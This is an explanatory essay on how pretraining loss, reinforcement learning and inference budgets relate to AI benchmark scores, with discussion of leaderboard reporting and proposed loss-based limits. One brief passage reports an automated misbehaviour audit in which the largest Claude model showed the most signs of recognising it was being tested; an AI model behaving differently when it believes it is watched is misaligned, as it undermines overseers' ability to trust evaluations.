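T is the number of tokens. A token the model was certain of adds nothing to the sum, one it gave a 50% chance adds 0.69, and one it gave a 1% chance adds 4.6. This average is also known as log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that it typically gave the right token a probability of about 40.5% (e^−0.904, a geometric mean).

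OpenAI's test text is a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it held out of training. Loss on this text has an advantage over public benchmarks because nobody posts answers to OpenAI's private code online. Loss also has no maximum score that models can reach, and OpenAI can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

OpenAI's published losses fall from about 0.99 to 0.73, and Anthropic's from 0.313 to 0.225. Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Anthropic's lower numbers therefore don't show that its models predict text three times as well. The choice of data affects the loss because repetitive code is easier to predict than varied code. Units matter just as much. A model that averages 0.9 per token averages 0.225 per character if its tokens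 are four characters long.

### Seven models

The other half of the comparison is a capability index, a single number estimated from a model's scores on many benchmarks. Kaplan used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports the losses and index values from the charts. The last column below adds Epoch AI's public index, with its 90% intervals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both indexes. GPT-5, released fourteen months later, scores 150 on the public one.

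| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) |
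| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) |

("Claude 3.6" is the popular name for an update that Anthropic itself also called Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.002, while their score rose by 22 points on Anthropic's version of the index and 18 on Epoch AI's. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by about 0.08, forty times as much.

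Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives a rough idea of how much the tiny drop in loss could raise the index. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower and its index value is 10 points higher. At that rate, a drop of 0.002 would add 0.7 points, which leaves more than 21 points of o3's 22-point gain unexplained. The rate probably overstates the effect of pretraining, because GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o and may also have had better post-training.

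GPT-4.5 also shows that a model with lower loss can score lower. It had the best base model of OpenAI's four but scored 12 points below o3. A regulatory ban on models with a loss under 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3.

The Claude models show the same pattern with smaller numbers. The October 2024 update is weak evidence on its own because the interval for its public score extends down to 130, the score of the model it replaced. The rise to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is much clearer, at more than 7 points on both versions of the index. Comparisons within a company are more reliable here than comparisons between companies, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

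Open models, whose weights anyone can download, offer a check that doesn't depend on either company's loss figures. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as its ordinary chat model V3, and Epoch AI scores R1 at 139.7 and V3 at 133.1. Alibaba released two versions of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in July 2025. The version trained to think at length scores 144.8, and the other scores 139.0. These gaps of around 6 points are much smaller than o3's lead over GPT-4o, but DeepSeek released R1 less than a month after V3, while OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o.

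In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov extended the question to open reasoning models in general. Ivanov estimates that at a fixed loss, meaning with no improvement in the base model's text prediction, index scores rise 52% as fast as the best open models' scores do (95% interval 35 to 75%). If so, about half the progress of open reasoning models comes from something other than better text prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models.

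### When the index sped up

Index scores began to climb faster at roughly the time companies started using reinforcement learning heavily, as we would expect if it was behind these gains. According to Epoch AI, the best score of any reasoning model has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. In a separate fit, Epoch AI estimates that scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024. That is five months before the first reasoning model came out, so either that date is imprecise or something else had already begun to help.

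In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores kept their old pace until late 2025, then also began to rise about twice as fast. Many people credit that later speed-up to AI agents helping to write the code for new models. The blogger suspects instead that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did.

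That explanation is simpler because it needs only one cause for two similar events, but it can't fully explain Anthropic's case. Claude's pretraining loss fell from 0.279 to 0.250 between February 2025 and April 2026, so its base models were also improving. The explanation fits OpenAI better because its loss stayed flat.

### Why tests with checkable answers rise most

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards depends on automatic checking, and so does any benchmark that must grade thousands of answers at low cost. Mathematics problems with a single numerical answer and coding tasks with unit tests suit both purposes. A developer can collect or generate as many of these as it has the budget to train on. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with their own rules for reward. No program can check the soundness of a business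 plan as cheaply, so such work is less common in both training and benchmarks.

Reinforcement learning teaches procedures faster than facts, even when the answers are equally easy to check. A model that hasn't stored a university's founding year, and guesses among a thousand candidates, earns a reward about once in a thousand attempts, and that reward teaches it only one date. A model that solves one equation in five is rewarded far more often, and each reward strengthens habits, such as substituting the result back into the equation, that also help with the next one. A right-or-wrong verdict also carries at most one bit of information, while storing the founding year takes about ten.

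A loss test gives the model one chance to predict each token, while a mathematics test lets o3 try an approach, notice a contradiction and start again, and counts only the final answer. OpenAI wrote in a post that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). A model can therefore get much better at using long reasoning without any change in its loss.

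Li's tests of open models fit this account well. They found rapid progress at a fixed model size on GPQA Diamond and almost none on SimpleQA. Scores also differ between subjects whose answers are all easy to check. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the Epoch index down by field. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 despite a lower overall score. Automatic checking makes a skill easier to train, but how much the skill improves probably depends a good deal on what each company chose to train its models to do.

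For the same reason, o3's 12-point lead over GPT-4.5 doesn't mean o3 is better at everything. GPT-4.5, with its better base model, may have recalled more facts or written better prose, but those strengths would add little to its score on an index that weights reasoning tests heavily.

### What equal losses leave mixed together

The comparison shows that post-training can raise measured ability a great deal without a better base model, but it doesn't show what post-training added. o3 may have learned methods that GPT-4o lacked. It also writes far more before it answers, so some of its lead comes from extra inference compute, which GPT-4o did not get. And training on thousands of checkable mathematics and coding problems is practice for tests made of similar problems. The base model's loss can't distinguish these explanations, because none of them changes the base model. It also wouldn't reveal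 test questions that leaked into the post-training data.

The Claude series comes slightly closer to separating the effect of extended thinking from that of other changes. Epoch AI classes both the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as non-reasoning models, so a long chain of thought can't account for the 3 or 4 points between them. The larger gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which added an optional extended thinking mode. But Anthropic also changed other things in the four months between the October version and 3.7, so comparing the two releases can't show how much extended thinking contributed.

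Equal loss doesn't strictly prove an equal base model, either. OpenAI measured its models' loss on code, and a base model could get better at French history or organic chemistry without predicting that code any better. Ivanov's result makes this less worrying, because the estimate for open models was about the same with code, web text or miscellaneous pretraining data. A general improvement in the base model would very likely have lowered OpenAI's loss by more than 0.002.

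There is also disagreement about how to describe the gain. Pachocki argues that other modern AI techniques mostly draw on intelligence that comes from pretraining. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it. On this view, GPT-4o's base model already had much of the ability that o3 later showed. That may be right, but an ability GPT-4o couldn't use didn't help a user who needed an equation solved in 2024. The 22-point gain could be real under either description, provided that it holds on new problems.

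### Base models start improving again

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Over the same period, the score on Epoch AI's benchmark index rose from 126 to 153.

In February 2026, the loss began to fall about seven times as fast. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 published models (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). It found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until that month and by 0.156 a year afterwards. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761, meaning it typically gave the right token a probability of about 47%. An unreleased model that METR left out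 of the fit had reached 0.732.

The sevenfold figure is uncertain. Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The comparison covers only thirteen models, and OpenAI concedes that its held-out text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected its figures for the change. This weakens the comparison with GPT-4 more than the one between GPT-4o and o3.

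Something like training on the test task could affect even a loss curve. If OpenAI had begun to include more of its codebase in pretraining, its models would have become better at predicting the held-out part, which shares the same libraries and coding habits. Nothing published suggests that this happened, but a second curve on unrelated text would help to rule it out.

The reason for the acceleration is also open to dispute. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks that OpenAI was catching up. On this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power within a few months. That would produce a sharp but temporary acceleration. gw presents this as the default explanation rather than established fact, and it is a sensible starting point because it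 requires nothing unusual to have happened.

METR also sees a speed-up in Anthropic's curve, but it is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Based on the published values, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, then by about 0.043 a year to Anthropic's best internal model in November. The rate roughly doubled, though including an unreleased model somewhat exaggerates the increase.

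The trend in the index did not change when the trend in loss did. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI gained about 8 points in the seven months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, or 13 a year, close to the pace of reasoning models since 2024. METR's own capability index shows no break either. This is puzzling if a better base model is supposed to improve everything built on it.

In a December 5 research note, three METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better answers, separately from how well they predict text. Both indices let models use tokens flexibly, so either kind of progress would raise scores on both. OpenAI could have first improved how its models use long answers, while loss stayed flat, and then improved the base model, and the index would still have risen in a nearly straight line. Techkoll stresses that this is a hypothesis, and METR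 reviews such notes less strictly than its reports. If it is right, a steady trend in scores is not evidence that the source of the gains has stayed the same.

### How loss can mislead

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that companies agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not go past each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan values loss as a research tool, particularly for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to basing a limit on it. His main objection is that loss leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds, as o3 illustrates.

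Anthropic's newest models also show that loss still doesn't reliably rank models with similar base models. Claude Opus 5.5 has a loss of 0.243 and scores 177.4 on Anthropic's index. An internal model from August has a lower loss, 0.238, but also a lower score, 175.8. Fable 5.2 has almost the same loss as that internal model, 0.237, but scores 179.4. These differences are much smaller than those of 2024 and 2025.

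According to 机器之心's account of the other objections, a company can easily make its loss look worse. It can change how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) shrinks near the end of pretraining, add a second training goal, or leave the test text in a format that was rare in the model's training data. These choices need not weaken the final product, and customers do not pay for low loss. Looking weaker on a capability index is harder, because the company must either sell a worse model or lie about its results.

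Unlike a company trying to impress buyers with high benchmark scores, a company that wants to stay under a limit has a reason to make its model's loss look worse than it should. Deliberate distortion isn't a serious worry for the curves from 2023 to 2025, since no limit existed when OpenAI and Anthropic trained those models. But the same technical choices can shift loss by accident, which is another reason not to read much into differences of a few thousandths.

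Kaplan also expects a limit on loss alone to lead companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller base models, and argues that this could be less safe. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, where lower scores mean less misbehaviour, the smallest model scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67. Kaplan accepts that four models are weak evidence, and the largest also showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested. More predictably, benchmark scores would depend even more on skills that a program can check.

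### Better algorithms rather than bigger runs

Kaplan credits the sharp fall in loss to better algorithms rather than a return to training much larger models, and writes that algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the best available at the time. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, 10^26 operations would be enough to pretrain a model with 200 billion parameters on about 83 trillion tokens.

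California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models count as frontier models. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that threshold in a single training run.

The coding company Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* describes a base model that matches the one behind DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the training computation, at a cost of around $0.5 million. Magic compared the models by their loss on private code, which measures text prediction, so the result doesn't by itself show that they perform equally well on finished tasks.

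However, "algorithmic progress" can cover a more efficient network, cleaner pretraining text and better reinforcement learning, and Kaplan does not estimate how much each contributed. A more efficient network lowers the loss and should help with many kinds of work, while better reinforcement learning can raise scores on checkable tasks without changing the loss, as it did for o3. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. The operations used to train one finished model are only part of that computing.

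## How much of the reasoning models' gain comes from longer thinking

OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-4o by 22 index points although the two had almost the same base model, and some of that lead came from o3 writing far more before it answered. The size of that share matters for cost because a developer pays for better training once, across all users, while longer thinking adds to the cost of every question. Testers need a model's scores at several token budgets to separate the two effects, but many published results include only one budget.

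### Scores as curves

Running one model with larger and larger budgets produces a curve. The philosopher Toby Ord describes its usual shape in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought. Between about 20% and 80%, the score tends to rise by a constant number of points each time spending grows tenfold. The curve has to flatten eventually, because no model can score above 100%. In the middle stretch it follows

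S = a + b · log₁₀ T

The score is S = a + b log₁₀(T), where T is the number of tokens per question in thousands, a is the score with 1,000 tokens, and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase in tokens adds. A better model has a higher a, b or both, while a bigger token budget for the same model raises only T.

Suppose an old model has a = 30 and a new one has a = 36, with b = 15 for both.

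| Tokens per question | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 36 |
| 10,000 | 45 | 51 |
| 100,000 | 60 | 66 |

If the developer tested the old model with 1,000 tokens and the new one with 100,000, it would report a jump from 30% to 66%. Only 6 of those 36 points come from the better model, and the other 30 come from the larger token budget. A single score can also hide progress. If the old model used 10,000 tokens and the new one used 4,000, both would score 45%, and the scores alone wouldn't show that the new model needed 60% fewer tokens.

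METR (2026) reviewed ways to reduce such curves to one number. A tester can fix the budget and compare scores, which gives a lead of 6 points here, or fix the score and compare the budgets needed to reach it, which gives a reduction of 60%. The first method works well if the curves are flat, but is less useful if scores are still rising at high budgets. The second doesn't work when a new model reaches scores its predecessor could hardly have reached on any budget, and METR sees some reason to think this happens often. In those cases the new model's curve is steeper as well as higher, so the size of its lead depends on the budget.

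### Ord's decomposition of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Ord applied this reasoning to real models in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with its predecessor, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, using scores from Epoch AI on three tests: the hardest level of MATH, GPQA Diamond, and OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME competition.

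Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI tried to separate the gains from training and longer thinking by turning off Claude 3.7's extended thinking. The model still beat Claude 3.6, and they credited about half the improvement to training and half to longer thinking. But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 wrote a chain of thought about twice as long as Claude 3.6's, so some of the gain they credited to training came from the extra tokens. Ho and Berg acknowledged this source of uncertainty.

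To correct for the difference in token use, Ord plotted Claude 3.7's scores against the number of tokens used, on a logarithmic scale, and fitted a straight line. He used the line to estimate what Claude 3.7 would score with only as many tokens as Claude 3.6 used. The gap between that estimate and Claude 3.6's actual score is the gain at a fixed token count, which Ord calls the RL boost. The rise along the line from the estimate to Claude 3.7's best result is the gain from using more tokens.

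| Test | Gain at a fixed token count | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The higher scores took many more tokens. On MATH, Claude 3.7's longest chains of thought were about 30 times as long as Claude 3.6's answers, and on GPQA Diamond the best results took more than ten times as many tokens.

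Ord had to assume that Anthropic built both models on the same base model. The pretraining losses that Anthropic published a year later support this, since they are the same for both models. Claude 3.6, which Ord calls the base model, had already gone through post-training, so the RL boost includes everything Anthropic changed in post-training between the two releases.

The percentages also depend on the token budget at which one measures the effect of training. Ord measured it at Claude 3.6's small budget and had no data on how Claude 3.6 would perform with 30 times as many tokens. If the extra tokens would not have raised Claude 3.6's score, then training accounts for all 34 points on MATH at the large budget. Ord accepts that reinforcement learning taught Claude 3.7 to use long chains of thought, but counts the resulting gain as inference because users have to pay for the extra tokens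 every time.

That choice is sensible for a question about cost. It means that a user who held Claude 3.7 to Claude 3.6's token count would lose 28 of the 34 points, though training may still account for more than 18% of the improvement.

### Why 100 times more thinking might equal 10,000 times more training

A month later, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord asked what companies gain from more reinforcement learning. His main evidence is two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, from OpenAI's launch of the model. One shows accuracy as o1 thinks for longer, and the other shows accuracy as its training continues. Both plot compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis that covers roughly a hundredfold increase.

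Over that range, longer thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. More training raised it from about 33% to 66%, which Ord treats as half the slope, or 15 points per tenfold increase. If i is the multiple of inference compute and r is the multiple of reinforcement learning compute, the gain in points is

ΔS = 30 · log₁₀ i + 15 · log₁₀ r

Multiplying reinforcement learning compute by r adds as many points as multiplying thinking compute by i when r = i². Ten times more reinforcement learning therefore adds as many points as about three times more thinking (√10 ≈ 3.2), and matching the gain from 100 times more thinking takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

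The estimate of 10,000 is rounded. The rise from 33% to 66% is a little more than half as steep as the rise from longer thinking, and using the exact slope gives about 4,300. A later OpenAI chart shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% as training compute grew 10,000-fold over the training of o1 and then o3, which gives about 7,400. Values read off published charts can't settle these differences, but all three figures support the view that scores rise much more slowly with training compute than with thinking.

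Ord also checked the formula against charts comparing o1 with o3. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach a given score, as the formula predicts. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3 on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench, but this is weaker evidence because OpenAI has not said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received.

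Scaling up reinforcement learning can be worth the money despite poor returns if it starts out cheap. In Ord's illustration, reinforcement learning for o1 added 1% to the cost of pretraining, and the tenfold increase for o3 brought that to 10%. OpenAI would then have paid about 9% more for training, once, for a gain that would otherwise triple the cost of every answer. This advantage disappears when reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, because another tenfold increase then multiplies the total training bill by 5.5. xAI's launch chart suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point in July 2025.

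### Objections to Ord's estimates

The decomposition covers one pair of models and three tests, and the exchange rate relies on one company's charts. Both training slopes come from versions of AIME, whose answers are whole numbers that a program can easily check. Other companies keep their training curves secret. Ord argues that these companies' reinforcement learning can't be scaling much better than OpenAI's because their models perform about as well, but a rival could reach the same performance with a better base model and less efficient reinforcement learning, or the reverse.

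Scores also can't exceed 100%, so a straight line can't fit them indefinitely. This matters most for OTIS Mock AIME, where the fitted line comes close to that limit. Ord tried S-shaped curves there and still found that the gain at a fixed token count was substantially smaller than the gain from using more tokens. The exact figure of 92% is unreliable, but using more tokens still seems to account for the larger share of the gain in these models.

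The exchange rate also applies only to doing more of the same training, so Ord's slopes don't limit the gains from better practice tasks or a better training algorithm. A developer that finds either can improve its model without multiplying the compute, as Magic did in pretraining.

Developers can also use the results of longer thinking as training material. A model may need 100,000 tokens to find a good solution, but the developer can remove the dead ends and train the next model on the solution alone. DeepSeek did something similar when it trained small Llama and Qwen models on R1's written answers, and Sina Weibo's researchers gave VibeThinker-3B higher rewards for shorter correct solutions. Some of the spending that would recur with every question then becomes a one-time training cost. This doesn't affect Ord's measurement of Claude 3.7, but it weakens the argument that future users must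 keep paying for the same gain.

Ord's forecast has held up less well than the measurements. In November 2025 Ord expected perhaps another jump or two from reinforcement learning, after which inference would be the only form of compute left to scale. Three months later OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster. Kaplan attributes such improvements mostly to algorithms, which gave base models a way to improve besides added compute. Ord may still be right that adding raw compute to reinforcement learning has become expensive.

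### Larger jobs and more expensive jobs

An agent will use more tokens to complete a ten-hour programming job than a ten-minute one, just as a human programmer would charge more. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses this point to reply to Ord in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026). Greenblatt proposes judging an AI system's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task, and reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from raising that fraction.

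Suppose a programmer costs $120 an hour. An old agent does a one-hour job for $6, and a new agent does a ten-hour job for $60. The new agent's job costs ten times as much, but both agents cost 5% as much as the programmer. This kind of progress could continue indefinitely without making AI uneconomical. If the ten-hour job cost $600 instead, the new agent would cost 50% as much as the programmer, and one more improvement of that kind would make the agent more expensive than the programmer.

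Greenblatt expects an agent's costs to grow in proportion to task length up to some point, after which extra spending helps less and less. With better models, that point comes at longer tasks. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came from this shift, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably involved spending much more relative to human cost. This is an informed guess, and Greenblatt says that the charts in the post use invented data.

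Ord's earlier *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) used real data from a METR chart that compares spending with time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes in half of its attempts. Dividing spending by time horizon gives a cost per hour of human work. At their cheapest, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about 40 cents an hour and o3 cost $40, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Hourly costs rose steeply near the limit of what each agent could do. GPT-5 went from $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour.

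Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, which Ord calls moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. The sample is small, though, and METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from o1's prices. Ord warns that the real costs could be several times lower.

Using the budget as the cost can also greatly overstate what a customer would pay for tasks near the agent's limit. In METR's chart, spending is the maximum allowed on each task, and most tasks finish well below it. Suppose an agent solves typical two-hour tasks for $5, but its estimated horizon reaches two hours only if it can spend up to $240 on a few much longer ones. Dividing $240 by two hours gives $120 an hour for work that typically costs $2.50 an hour.

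Ord and Greenblatt disagree about whether the cost of using AI to do an hour of human work has risen from one generation of models to the next. They disagree less about principle than their exchange suggests. Like Greenblatt, Ord compares the cost of agents with human wages, and he writes that AI would stay equally competitive if task lengths and costs both tripled every year.

Greenblatt's argument also does not undermine Ord's decomposition of Claude 3.7. A competition problem still takes a person just as long to solve, so using 30 times as many tokens on it multiplies the ratio of the model's cost to the human cost by 30. That meets Greenblatt's definition of inference scaling, though the ratio can remain tiny. For example, a 30,000-token chain of thought costs 45 cents at $15 per million tokens, while a person paid $120 an hour who takes 12 minutes costs $24.

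Data from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) bear on the dispute. Its paper *More compute, more capability* plots the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task against the time the task takes a skilled person, for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks. The number of tokens grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times the tokens. Greenblatt expects tenfold growth. If growth is slower, longer tasks need fewer tokens per hour of human work.

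This favours Greenblatt, but not decisively. AISI's own rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. Unless those figures are very loose, they rise much more steeply than AISI's fitted power law. The cost of the cheapest successful run also leaves out the money spent on failed runs. Because the plot combines models from several years, it can't show whether newer models cost more for the same task.

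To settle the question, METR or a similar organisation would need to run successive models on the same tasks with the same harness and record the cost of every run, including failed ones. It could then compare those costs with what a human would be paid for tasks at each model's time horizon. If the ratio of model cost to human cost rises with each release, Ord is right that the headline trend in time horizons partly reflects unsustainable spending. If the ratio stays flat, costs are growing mostly because the models are doing longer tasks.

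### What larger budgets add

McFadyen and colleagues measured curves directly. Besides raising the token limit, they used two other simple techniques. When a model's working text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary, so the model could continue beyond its normal input limit. The model could also submit up to 999 answers per task, but the software stopped it once it kept repeating itself.

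The main experiment covered six models and five benchmarks. Two sets of earlier cybersecurity tests brought the totals to 12 models and seven benchmarks, but no benchmark included all 12 models. The table gives the average gain, in points, from each technique in the main experiment.

| Benchmark | Budget above the usual maximum | Best of many submissions instead of the first | Ten short attempts instead of one long one |
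|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

These gains overlap, so they can't be added together. In the last column, the total number of tokens stays the same, and a task counts as solved if any of the ten attempts solves it (pass@10). For HealthBench, an answer counts as a success in the last two columns if it earns more than about 38% of the available marks.

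Testers already allow up to 16 million tokens per task on SWE-Bench Pro, and nearly doubling that limit barely raises scores, so the small figures in the first column don't mean that thinking is useless for software. The usual limit on Humanity's Last Exam is only 64,000 tokens, which leaves much more room to improve.

The figures for repeated submissions partly reflect generous scoring, because one correct answer among many earned full credit. When McFadyen and colleagues instead graded models without feedback on their first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro. A programmer would therefore benefit from the extra attempts, but a patient asking a medical question might well get the worse final answer.

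The study also compares generations of reasoning models, as Ord had asked for. All six models ran with the same harness and budgets, so a newer model's lead can't come from a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues measured whether each model could solve a task at least twice in five attempts, how consistently it solved the tasks within its reach, and how many tokens it needed. The comparison covered the five main benchmarks and one of the cybersecurity tests. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks, solved them more consistently on five, and needed fewer tokens on four.

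The curves rose between May 2025 and March 2026, mostly because models solved harder tasks and failed less often. Token savings contributed too, but they were smaller and less regular. Newer models also gained less from many short attempts. On FrontierMath, the three newest solved fewer problems with ten short attempts than with one long one, apparently because they had learned to use a long run well.

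A low token budget can make progress look slower than it is. AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity tasks that models complete 80% of the time, using caps of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. The higher cap raised the estimate for one recent model from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Across the leading models of the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper with the higher cap than with the lower one. With a low cap, scores rise less than the ability they are supposed to measure, which is the opposite of benchmark inflation.

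### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro

A leaderboard usually lists a model's name beside each score, although the score also depends on the harness and the inference budget. *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, audited 26 entries across 11 benchmarks and found that undisclosed combinations of models, extra inference compute, tools and answer checkers were pervasive. Its leading example is Humanity's Last Exam, on which GPT-5.5 scores 41.4% and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 57.2%. The Pro version is the same model with parallel reasoning, and according to the paper both results appear on leaderboards as "GPT-5.5".

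As the paper says, the 15.8-point difference doesn't come from a better model. It doesn't come mainly from longer thinking either, because only the higher-scoring run used tools. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports scores for the missing combinations.

| System | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8 | 52.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 42.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 43.1 | 57.2 |

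GPT-5.5 Pro with tools scores 15.8 points higher than GPT-5.5 without them, and at least two-thirds of that gain comes from the tools. Tools add 10.8 points to GPT-5.5 and 14.1 to GPT-5.5 Pro, while switching to Pro adds 1.7 points without tools and 5.0 with them. OpenAI also charges six times as much per token for Pro, so it makes sense to turn on tools before switching to Pro for questions like these.

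Upgrading from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 made much less difference than turning on tools. The upgrade added 1.6 points without tools and almost nothing with them, and GPT-5.5 Pro did slightly worse with tools than GPT-5.4 Pro. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 35.4%, so giving the older model more computation raised the score more than switching to the newer one.

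Companies also change how they test their models between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that OpenAI's AIME results used a majority vote among 64 sampled answers for o1 and among 8 for o3. By GPT-5 the company had apparently dropped voting and added tools. Comparing the three published scores therefore means comparing different test methods as well as different models.

Most of this confusion would go away if testers published a curve of score against spending for each system and stated its tools and rules for choosing an answer. With curves for two models, a reader could see how far one leads at any budget and how much less it spends to reach a given score. To report a single score, the tester has to choose one budget for everyone, although a student with a homework question and a company looking for a security flaw would spend very different amounts. METR cites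 criticism of fixed-budget scores from Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, in its discussion of models that keep improving at high levels of spending.

Curves of score against inference compute are expensive to produce because the tester has to run long attempts to find where more compute stops helping. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* suggests letting an AI system spend until its performance levels off or, if cost matters, until it has spent more than a person would. The human spending limit seems reasonable for ordinary work but is less suitable for problems that no person has solved.

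### Navier–Stokes and the price of a real result

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which has carried a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute since 2000. The agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow in three dimensions, can develop a singularity in finite time. Quanta Magazine reports that about 10,000 agents took part and that the proof passed a formal check in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step.

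The proof shows more clearly than any benchmark score could that an ability can be real even if it takes a lot of compute. The agents couldn't have memorised a published answer because none existed, and no lenient grading rule could have made a false proof pass. The theorem is true whether one agent found the proof in a minute or thousands found it over several days.

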